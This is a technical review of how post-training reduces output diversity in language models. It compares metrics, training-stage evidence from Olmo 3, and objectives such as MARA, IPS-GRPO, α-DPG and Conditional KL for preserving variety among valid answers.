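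Pass@k needs an automatic check. If c of n responses to a problem are correct, the standard unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k curve doesn't measure how many methods a model uses, and a model that uses only one method per problem can still score 100%. The curve's shape depends on how success is distributed across problems. If a model solves every problem half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both figures are 50%.

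Guessing also inflates pass@k. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's responses are correct. This removes lucky guesses. But Cover@τ measures reliability, so a model that always gives the same correct response to each problem gets the highest score.

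### How alike current models' answers are

In "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

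That comparison makes the similarity look more striking than it is, because two responses to the same prompt share a topic even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the pairs in the original study still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as same-prompt pairs with different ideas, which are a fairer baseline.

Their labels for the time metaphors also correct the study's best-known example, in which responses formed two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The models instead have one dominant answer and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses. In responses from 43 of the original models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

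The rare answers show that a model can still produce alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less predictable metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable responses to about 34% under the strongest wordings. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the labelling model could classify fewer responses.

A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that favors it may resemble people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Two other studies compare models with people. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, the most common answer was about twice as dominant among models as among people. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) prompted GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for diversity,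 but the wording of their teaching materials still overlapped 66% more than that of human-written ones. The prompting changed the models' vocabulary more than the kinds of comments they gave on students' work.

Differences between models are a poor guide to variety within a single model. In the census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, while most other models usually gave a different answer. This adds variety across models, but someone who asks Fable 5 again will get the same answer.

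By most measures, variety within models has recently fallen while variety between models has risen. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models from five families, one per family per year from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording and format. Among the measures that changed significantly, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, and different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Measured by embedding similarity alone, however, the distance between different models fell by 10%. Patel, Crossman and colleagues also relied on embeddings in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) and concluded that models are converging.

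The ranking of models by diversity also depends on the prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other commercial models and found that none was the most diverse on every kind of query. Comparisons of released models can't identify what causes differences in diversity, because the models differ in data, size and training method at once.

### Where variety falls during training

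Comparing checkpoints from one model's training gives better evidence. Kirk et al. (2023) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made responses less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. West and Potts (2025) found that base models gave more diverse outputs than aligned ones in a study of randomness and creativity.

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the checkpoints from every stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters. The Think version is trained to reason at length before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance between responses,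 as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't maximize a reward. The Think model learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. A collapsed model can therefore recover at least some variety when it trains on broader data.

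Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct versions to their data. But Instruct also had a different starting point and learned from examples without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. Telling the Think models to skip their reasoning lowered accuracy without restoring variety, which rules out the reasoning format at answer time as the cause.

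The figures include wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on the coding test HumanEval. Most of the measured loss on HumanEval therefore came from the removal of errors. However, general text embeddings capture differences between programs only crudely, and Think's correct solutions were still more alike than the base model's when compared by program structure.

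RL-Zero's good result is less impressive under the same filter. Its versions kept 93% of the base model's variety but solved only 50–61% of school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Their stories were as varied as the base model's but no better. Reinforcement learning preserved variety partly because it changed the model less.

Variety can still rise at some stages. Reinforcement learning made Think's answers slightly more varied on most tasks, chiefly in code and summarization, and preference optimization did so on a few mathematics and coding tasks. By contrast, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage, including the last, on two sets of general prompts. It measured variety by how surprising each new response was given the earlier ones. The tests were pre-registered, so the analysis couldn't be chosen to fit the results.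 Both findings can be right because they concern different prompts and measures.

Two further studies suggest that the loss is worse in larger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) grouped stories beginning "Once upon a time" by meaning. It found that instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than base models, and that this variety mostly fell as the instruction-tuned models got larger. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which mainly studied answers about climate change, found that base models gave the most diverse answers and that larger post-trained models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones.

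### Whether reinforcement learning shrinks what a model can solve

On mathematics and code, the debate has centered on pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but does not teach it to solve new ones.

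Low entropy explained only part of the gap between the trained model and the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems.

Some replies attributed the base models' correct answers to lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if a language model also judged the reasoning correct. Under this scoring, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of AIME problems, up to k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning themselves on the hardest problems that each model solved. For school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems. For AIME, they could judge only six problems, and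 the base model had at least one sound solution to five of them. Guessing therefore matters on AIME, but it can't explain everything the base models solved.

Other replies found that the result depends on the task and the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained model with 7 billion parameters fell behind its base model at k = 64 on AIME, while one with 32 billion never did. Both stayed ahead on logic puzzles that were probably rare in the pretraining data. In controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), pass@128 rose above the base model's only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

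The result can also depend on the starting model. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) began reinforcement learning from a strong fine-tuned model, and the trained model scored higher than that starting model from k = 8 to k = 128. Its lead on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points to 1.2 over that range, but its lead on recent coding problems was still 5 points at k = 128.

Recent measurements show smaller differences at large k than early ones did. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, with 512 samples per problem.

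| Attempts (k) | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

The base model's lead at k = 256 is too small to count as a crossover. Yang showed that many published crossovers have the same problem. Values of pass@k at neighboring k come from the same responses, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Of nine public models tested at the usual length limits, only one met this standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for multiple tests.

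Length limits can create or hide a crossover, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of tokens on 31% of its responses and its trained version on 12%. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens.

With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed crossovers for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, which led by 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed by about 2 points at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment, Yang compared training methods for a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on 3,000 problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base throughout.

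The deficit came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

A low-entropy target distribution can't explain why a trained model's pass@k would fall below the base model's. With a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e^(1/β), so its pass@k is at least as high as the base model's, however small β is. A model that shifts probability from correct answers to wrong ones has not reached that optimum, either because of how training updates it or because what it learned on some problems generalized badly to others.

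A KL penalty doesn't seem to prevent this loss of diversity at the weights people use. One of Yang's four GRPO versions had a weak penalty. Yue and colleagues tried a weight of β = 0.001 and got a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than without the penalty. Li et al. (2026) also say in *The Choice of Divergence* that pass@k often falls, and they blame both reverse KL and the lack of any penalty.

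### Causes outside the objective

Supervised fine-tuning is the clearest case of a model losing diversity without a reward. It minimizes forward KL from the training data to the model, which penalizes the model for missing answers that appear in the data, so if variety still falls, the most likely reason is that the data are narrow. A model that perfectly imitates two similar teachers will be about as varied as the two together. Fine-tuning can still raise pass@k, as it did in Yang's experiment, because the examples may teach the model to solve more problems while making its answers more alike.

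Another possible cause is the taste of the people who label preference data. The paper that introduced the prompting method Verbalized Sampling in 2025 proposed that annotators favor familiar text, a tendency it called typicality bias. Suppose that the reward learned from their choices is the true quality of a response plus α ln π_ref(y), where the reference model's probability stands in for familiarity. The optimum of the standard objective becomes

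$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Even a slight bias toward familiar answers can reduce diversity. If α = 0.1 and one of two equally good answers is ten times as likely as the other under the reference model, people choose the familiar one about 56% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then produces it 100 times as often as the other, instead of 10 times, and at β = 0.05, 1,000 times as often. The loss of diversity therefore comes from both the bias in the labels and the small β that amplifies it.

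A team can look for this bias in its own data by taking pairs of responses that received equal quality ratings in a separate evaluation and checking whether annotators still prefer the response that is more probable under the reference model. The bias can't explain a loss of diversity in training with verifiable rewards, because no annotator chooses between correct answers there.

A narrow target is a plausible cause of lost diversity under direct preference optimization (DPO), since one-sided labels or a small β can each produce such a target. But the Olmo 3 results show that the method alone doesn't determine how much diversity is lost. DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity from Instruct and 4% from Think, which had already lost most of its diversity and was trained on different preference pairs. Attributing the drop to the objective would require comparing runs that start from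 the same model, use the same data, and differ only in the loss function or β.

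## Choosing an objective when many answers are valid

If the target distribution gives a good answer too little probability, the team needs to change the reward or the penalty. If the target is fine but training misses it, the team needs to change the divergence or the update instead. Comparing the trained model's odds with the target's shows which case applies.

### One prompt under four targets

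Suppose a prompt has two correct answers. The reference model gives one a probability of 10% and the other 1%, and spreads the remaining 89% evenly over 1,000 wrong answers. Correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β is 0.1. The table shows the standard target and three alternatives.

| Answer | Reference | Standard target | Rescaled rewards | Reward-proportional | Entropy weight doubled |
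|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 10% | 90.9% | 49.99% | 50% | 51.2% |
| Rare correct answer | 1% | 9.1% | 49.99% | 50% | 16.2% |
| All wrong answers | 89% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0% | 32.6% |

A user who keeps asking needs about 11 attempts on average to see the rare answer under the standard target, but two under rescaled rewards or reward-proportional sampling. That is an improvement if the task requires the answers to appear equally often, but not if it requires them to keep the reference model's proportions.

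### Rescaling rewards so that good answers tie

GX-Chen and colleagues produce equal shares by paying more for good answers that the reference model makes unlikely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold τ above which a reward counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, it chooses as an anchor z the one with the highest reference probability. Every good response y then earns

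$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Responses below the threshold keep their own rewards. In the example, the common answer still earns 1 and the rare one earns 1 + 0.1 ln 10, or 1.23. The bonus exactly cancels the effect of the reference model's higher probability for the common answer. It also removes any difference between the two answers' original rewards, so tiny differences in a reward model's scores for good answers stop mattering.

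The change takes two lines of code and uses reference probabilities that a KL penalty already requires. τ can be a constant for a verifiable reward, while for a reward model, GX-Chen and colleagues set it to an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

In one test of MARA, the model had to output 1 or 2 at random. Nearly every ordinary run had collapsed to one number on this task, but many MARA runs produced the two numbers in nearly equal shares and still learned the required format. In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts with one reward model and evaluated on separate prompts with another.

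| Method | Reward in training | Reward from the other model | Distinct answers per prompt | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

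On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. The table supports this fairly well for the forward-KL version. With reverse KL, the gain in distinct answers is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25, and embedding diversity is the lowest of all. MARA also scores higher on a reward model not used in training, which suggests that it wasn't just exploiting the training reward.

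MARA has three weaknesses. It does nothing at β = 0, because β multiplies the bonus. It also equalizes probability across responses rather than answers, so if one answer has twenty acceptable wordings and another has one, the first gets 95% of the target probability. Finally, the bonus can far exceed the original reward for long responses. Two correct proofs may differ by 100 nats in reference log-probability, which at β = 0.1 adds 10 to a reward that normally can't exceed 1. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA in effect weakens the KL penalty for high-reward responses. Above the threshold, that leaves only the reward to exclude strange text.

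### Dividing rewards by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for an answer by how often the policy gives it. In IPS-GRPO, the version built on group relative policy optimization, the reward for answer o is

$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat{p}(o),\,\epsilon)}$$

where p̂(o) is the answer's share of the sampled group and ε limits how large the scaled reward can get. Suppose a group of 16 contains the common correct answer 15 times and the rare one once. Their scaled rewards are 1.07 and 16, and the average is 2. The common answer is now below average, so its probability falls even though it is correct.

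The division changes the objective more than the formula suggests. The usual gradient multiplies each reward by the answer's probability, and the division cancels that factor. The update therefore follows the gradient of

$$\sum_o r(o) \ln p(o)$$

Maximizing this is the same as minimizing forward KL from a distribution proportional to reward. If all correct answers have equal rewards, the optimum gives each the same probability. But it also gives some probability to every other answer with a positive reward, however small. If a reward model scores each of the 1,000 wrong answers at 0.01, together they get 83% of the probability. Wrong answers therefore need a reward of exactly zero, and the paper's result also requires that no reward is negative.

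The paper trained a language model on the HypoSpace problems and measured how much of each problem's set of valid answers the model's samples recovered. FlowRL is another method that aims for a reward-matching distribution.

| Method | Causal diagrams | Block structures | Genetic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

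These gains are large and held over five random seeds, but they depend on tuning. On causal diagrams, IPS-GRPO recovered between 17.6% and 43.9% across five group sizes and three values of ε, and the 43.9% in the table is the best of those results. Recovery didn't rise steadily with group size. With groups of eight, the only value of ε large enough to take effect raised recovery from 27.5% to 42.0%, so limiting the correction can matter as much as making it.

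The group size also determines how rare an answer can be before the method becomes ineffective. An answer with a 9% share appears in 78% of groups of 16, but one with a 1% share appears in only 15%. With 1,000 equally good answers, almost every answer in a group occurs once, so all rewards grow by the same factor and the correction nearly vanishes.

IPS-GRPO preserves variety only among the answers it counts. In a small grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, GRPO learned to almost always choose the endpoint with 35 routes over the one with 7. IPS-GRPO kept both endpoints but used only a few routes to each. According to the paper, the method doesn't apply directly to algorithms such as PPO that learn a value function.

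MARA and IPS-GRPO have also both been used to generate molecules, with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, as the baseline. The results can't rank the two methods, because REINVENT performed differently in the two papers. MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, though on one task its molecules covered fewer distinct structural groups. IPS-GRPO's reported gains are far larger, such as 1,478 molecules against REINVENT's 1 on the ALL-AMIDE task. But at the same score threshold on that task, REINVENT needed 1,427 evaluations to find 100 molecules in the MARA paper and more than 5,000 in the IPS-GRPO paper.

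### Separate weights for entropy and reference likelihood

A KL penalty does two jobs with one weight. It rewards entropy and it rewards text that the reference model finds likely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own weight:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big] + \lambda H(\pi), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

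Setting λ equal to β gives the standard target. The method, Soft Preference Learning, trains on preference pairs and uses the same amount of compute as DPO. Its loss is the DPO loss with λ multiplying the policy's log-probabilities and β multiplying the reference model's. Omura and colleagues' H-DPO has the same loss, with α equal to λ/β. They got most of their gains by setting that ratio below 1, whereas Slocum and colleagues raise it.

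Slocum and colleagues call λ/β a global temperature because the optimal policy is the DPO policy with the probability of each whole response raised to the power β/λ, then normalized. Ordinary temperature adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, without accounting for the tokens that follow, so it can change which of two responses is more likely. A global temperature never does this.

In their first experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences about chat responses, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity, and Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings. Its text stayed readable at global temperatures up to 11, while ordinary temperatures above 1.5 mostly produced nonsense.

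In mathematics, the benefit of Soft Preference Learning depended on difficulty. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128, but it would not have helped a team that uses one response per question.

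Slocum and colleagues also prove that λ = 1 makes the policy's odds match people's preferences, apart from the remaining influence of the reference model. In practice, they got the best results with λ between β and 1. One reason may be noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their chat dataset, and much of that disagreement was probably random, so a policy that matched those labels would reproduce the raters' mistakes as well as their preferences.

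### Rewarding sets of answers

A reward can also score several responses together. Suppose a team draws two responses to the example prompt and pays 1 for each different correct answer among them. If the policy is always right and gives the common answer with probability q, the expected reward is

$$1 + 2q(1-q)$$

This is 1.17 at the standard target's proportions and reaches its maximum of 1.5 only at an even split, so the team doesn't need a penalty term to favor variety. But it does need several samples per prompt and a rule for deciding whether two answers differ.

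Training for pass@k avoids that rule by paying whenever at least one of k responses is correct. But it doesn't ask for variety, because a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the maximum. What it does is shift effort towards hard problems. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a small gain in p raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times that gain. With k = 8, this factor is 3.8 for a problem solved 10% of the time and 0.06 for one solved half the time. Improvement on moderately hard problems therefore nearly stops, which hurts anyone who will draw only one sample.

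### When training misses a good target

The methods above all change the training target. For proofs and programs, the filtered model is often a good enough target, since its answers are always correct and it keeps every method the reference model can produce. The remaining problem is to bring the trained model closer to it.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model p as an explicit target and vary the divergence. Their method, α-DPG, covers a range from forward KL at α = 0 to nearly reverse KL as α approaches 1. It gives each response the reward

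$$\hat{R}(y) = \min\!\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; M\right)$$

where M, set to 10 in their experiments, caps the reward. Suppose the target shares are 90.9% and 9.1%, but the policy has drifted to 99% and 1%. At α = 0, the common answer earns −0.08, the rare one earns 8.1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The update strongly favors the neglected answer. At α = 0.999, both correct answers earn about 0 and a wrong one still earns −1, which is ordinary right-or-wrong training with the scale shifted.

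They tested this in Lean, a programming language whose software checks formal proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems, then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 test problems.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO trained for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
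| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Every α-DPG run has the same target, so the spread in pass@256, from 81.5% to 88.5%, comes from the choice of divergence rather than from a narrow target. The practical gain over other methods is harder to judge. Each half point of pass@256 is one problem, so α = 0.25 solves four more problems than the starting model and three more than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. The setting α = 0.96 looks like the best compromise, with nearly GRPO's pass@1 and ten more problems solved in 256 attempts, but it is one of 13 values tried, and α = 0.97 solved only one more problem than GRPO. A simple bonus for unlikely correct proofs did about as well as α = 0.9.

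All these models are also far from their target. The filtered model would be right on its first attempt at every problem the starting model can solve at all, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. GRPO with β = 0.1 falls well short of its target, which gives a valid answer more than 99% of the time on any problem the starting model solves once in 200 attempts. The target doesn't account for the pass@1 of 61%, so the strong penalty evidently slowed training.

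α-DPG has to compute the starting model's probability for every response, which training with β = 0 can skip. It also needs the starting model's success rate on each prompt, but estimating this from four samples per problem worked as well as using 128. Without the cap M, training is unstable when α is 0.5 or lower. Kruszewski and colleagues tested only one model on one task, and they leave open whether low α helps by changing the path of training or the best policy the model can represent. They suggest raising α gradually during a run to find out.

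### Other divergences as penalties

Li et al. change the penalty for leaving the starting model. Their method, DPH-RL, replaces reverse KL with divergences that punish missing answers, such as forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the distances from two distributions to their midpoint. All of these are f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

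Since the sum averages over the starting model, a team can estimate it from responses generated before training. The policy continues to train on those responses as it learns the new task, and the team doesn't need to run a copy of the starting model during training. Li et al. report better pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on writing database queries, with less forgetting on other tasks.

One risk is that the stored responses include the starting model's mistakes, and a forward-KL penalty keeps more probability on those than reverse KL does. Rehearsing only correct responses would avoid this but would no longer protect skills that the verifier doesn't test. *SAGE* (2026) warns in its review of related work that removing or weakening the penalty, or switching to other f-divergences, often makes training unstable, leads the model to exploit the reward, or lowers pass@1. The Lean results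 do show a trade-off with pass@1, but Li et al. found gains on both measures, so the loss isn't inevitable.

### Penalizing only changes among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty resists two changes at once, the removal of wrong answers and the narrowing of correct ones. Moving from the reference model to the filtered model in the worked example costs 2.2 nats, even though the correct answers keep their proportions. Conditional KL, which Huang, Yan and colleagues propose, charges nothing for that move. It measures the divergence only among correct responses:

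$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+})$$

where the plus sign means conditioned on being correct. A policy that can represent any distribution can have perfect accuracy and the reference model's proportions at the same time. So with a right-or-wrong reward, the exact optimum is the filtered model at every positive β, whereas the standard objective only approaches it as β falls to zero.

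The estimated penalty for each correct response in a group is its log-ratio of policy to reference probability minus the average log-ratio over the group's correct responses. Wrong responses get no penalty. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0, the average is 2.4 and the differences are −0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. With β = 1, the response whose probability has grown by the largest factor loses 0.6 of reward, and the others gain 0.4 and 0.2. An ordinary penalty would have reduced the reward for all three.

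Huang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics. Over 20 passes through the data, Conditional KL with a weight of 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct responses as ordinary KL with a weight of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. Training without a penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on the hardest test, where Conditional KL held up better than ordinary KL. Conditional KL still limited accuracy slightly because, in a real network, updates to one response also affect others.

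The estimator's penalty is weakest on prompts that the model rarely solves, even though updates narrow the range of correct answers most on those prompts. The penalty's average strength is proportional to the number of correct responses minus one, divided by the group size. In a group of 16, it is 15 times as strong when all responses are correct as when only two are, and it vanishes when only one is. Larger groups on hard prompts would help.

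### Balancing strategies and preserving entropy

Frequency scaling can work on strategies instead of answers. Suppose a group contains 12 correct solutions that use algebra and 2 that use geometry. Dividing each solution's reward by the number of correct solutions that share its strategy gives an algebra solution 1/12 and a geometry solution 1/2. Both strategies receive the same total reward, so algebra's share no longer grows just because the model already uses it more.

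This equalizes strategies even if there was a good reason for the reference model to use one more often. When algebra succeeds far more often than the other strategies, using them all equally lowers pass@1. A team that only wants to stop drift can multiply each strategy's reward by that strategy's share of the reference model's correct solutions.

Entropy-preserving methods don't need to identify strategies. They act on single tokens, using the fact that entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages. A simple correction lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones:

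$$A'(a) = A(a) - c\,\big[\ln \pi(a) + H\big]$$

Setting c to the covariance between advantage and log-probability, divided by the variance of log-probability, keeps next-token entropy constant to first order under a natural gradient. The correction adds almost no computation, since training already computes these quantities. It is equivalent to an entropy bonus on the current token with a weight that adjusts automatically.

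Holding entropy constant can still lower the probability of good answers, though. In the earlier example with correct answers at 30% and 20% and a wrong one at 50%, entropy rises at first, so the rule offsets the increase by lowering the probability of the correct answer at 20%. Applying the correction only when entropy falls avoids this. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, is another simple option, but it risks the runaway entropy that Petrenko and colleagues saw.

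### How these objectives can backfire

A uniform entropy bonus rewards bad text when good answers are rare. In the worked example, doubling the entropy weight narrows the odds between the correct answers from 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1, but it also raises the total share of wrong answers from 0.04% to 33%, because each of the 1,000 wrong answers gains probability. If the initial 0.04% had all been on a single wrong answer, its share would have risen to only 1.5%.

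With right-or-wrong rewards, halving both weights cuts wrong answers to 0.3% and keeps the odds between correct answers at 3 to 1. This works because the odds depend on the ratio of the weights, while accuracy depends on their size. It doesn't work as well for graded rewards, because smaller weights also magnify small differences between good answers. Rewarding variety only among responses that pass a check, as MARA does, is safer.

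Equalizing the shares of accepted answers can amplify errors in the reward. Suppose the check in the worked example also accepts ten wrong answers, each with a reference probability of 0.01%. Their combined share is 0.9% under the standard target, but 83% if all accepted answers get equal shares. A low reference probability is evidence that something is wrong with an answer, and equalizing discards that evidence.

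Equalizing removes a reward model's slight, meaningless preferences among good answers, but if bad answers also receive high rewards, it makes them more common. Before using MARA or IPS-GRPO, a team should read a sample of responses that have high rewards and low reference probabilities. If many are bad, Conditional KL or α-DPG is a better choice, because their target leaves such responses at their original proportions. Limiting the bonus is a compromise. With MARA, a maximum bonus of β ln 10 can make a response at most ten times as likely, relative to the anchor, as it would be without the bonus.

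Frequency scaling also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. Molecules and multiple-choice answers are easy to match, but no two stories are identical. If every response counts as different, each has the same frequency and the scaling has no effect. HackerNoon's *Rewarding the Rare*, an article about a method that rewards unusual strategies, describes using a language model to judge whether two solutions take the same high-level approach. The article calls this surprisingly effective, and warns that grouping too finely would treat a renamed variable as a new strategy.

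Bad grouping can reverse the correction. In the example with algebra and geometry, suppose the judge puts each of the 12 algebra solutions in its own group but puts the two geometry solutions together. Each algebra solution then earns 1 and each geometry solution 1/2, so the common strategy gets 12 times the total reward of the rare one. The model may also learn during training to use wordings that the judge misclassifies as new ideas. A team should test the judge on pairs of solutions that people have labelled, and repeat the test during training. Comparing every pair among 16 solutions takes 120 judgments per prompt, but comparing each solution with one example from every existing group usually takes fewer.

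### Changing only how the model samples

Sampling changes require no training and are easy to undo, so they are worth trying before a new objective. A higher temperature adds variety, and a cut-off such as top-p removes the unlikely tokens that would otherwise degrade the text. Alternatively, top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one.

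Slocum and colleagues compared all of these with their own method, Soft Preference Learning. It beat every sampling approach in six of the nine pairings of quality and diversity measures, while a cut-off combined with a high temperature was competitive in the other three. Its advantage was larger over sampling without a cut-off. The DPO model named the doctor Amelia in both printed examples of two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and at a temperature of 1.4 one story broke down into fragments of code.

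No sampling setting can restore much variety to a model that has fully collapsed. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 99.9% and its only alternative 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the alternative to 1%. Raising it to 20% would take a temperature of about 5, which would ruin the rest of the response. Restoring variety to such a model requires returning to an earlier checkpoint or training it further.

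Keeping track of a model's earlier answers is often a better way to get variety than relying on randomness. Software can show the model those answers and ask for a different one, or ask for ten at once and pick from the list. This works well when one user wants many options, but to vary answers across users, the software also has to pick from the list at random. For a die roll, the software should draw the number itself. Prompts that only ask for originality are less effective, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with metaphors for time.

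### Matching the method to the task

The table is for a team that has already checked whether its target or its training is at fault. "Reliable" means that people who read high-reward responses, including rare ones, agree that the responses are good.

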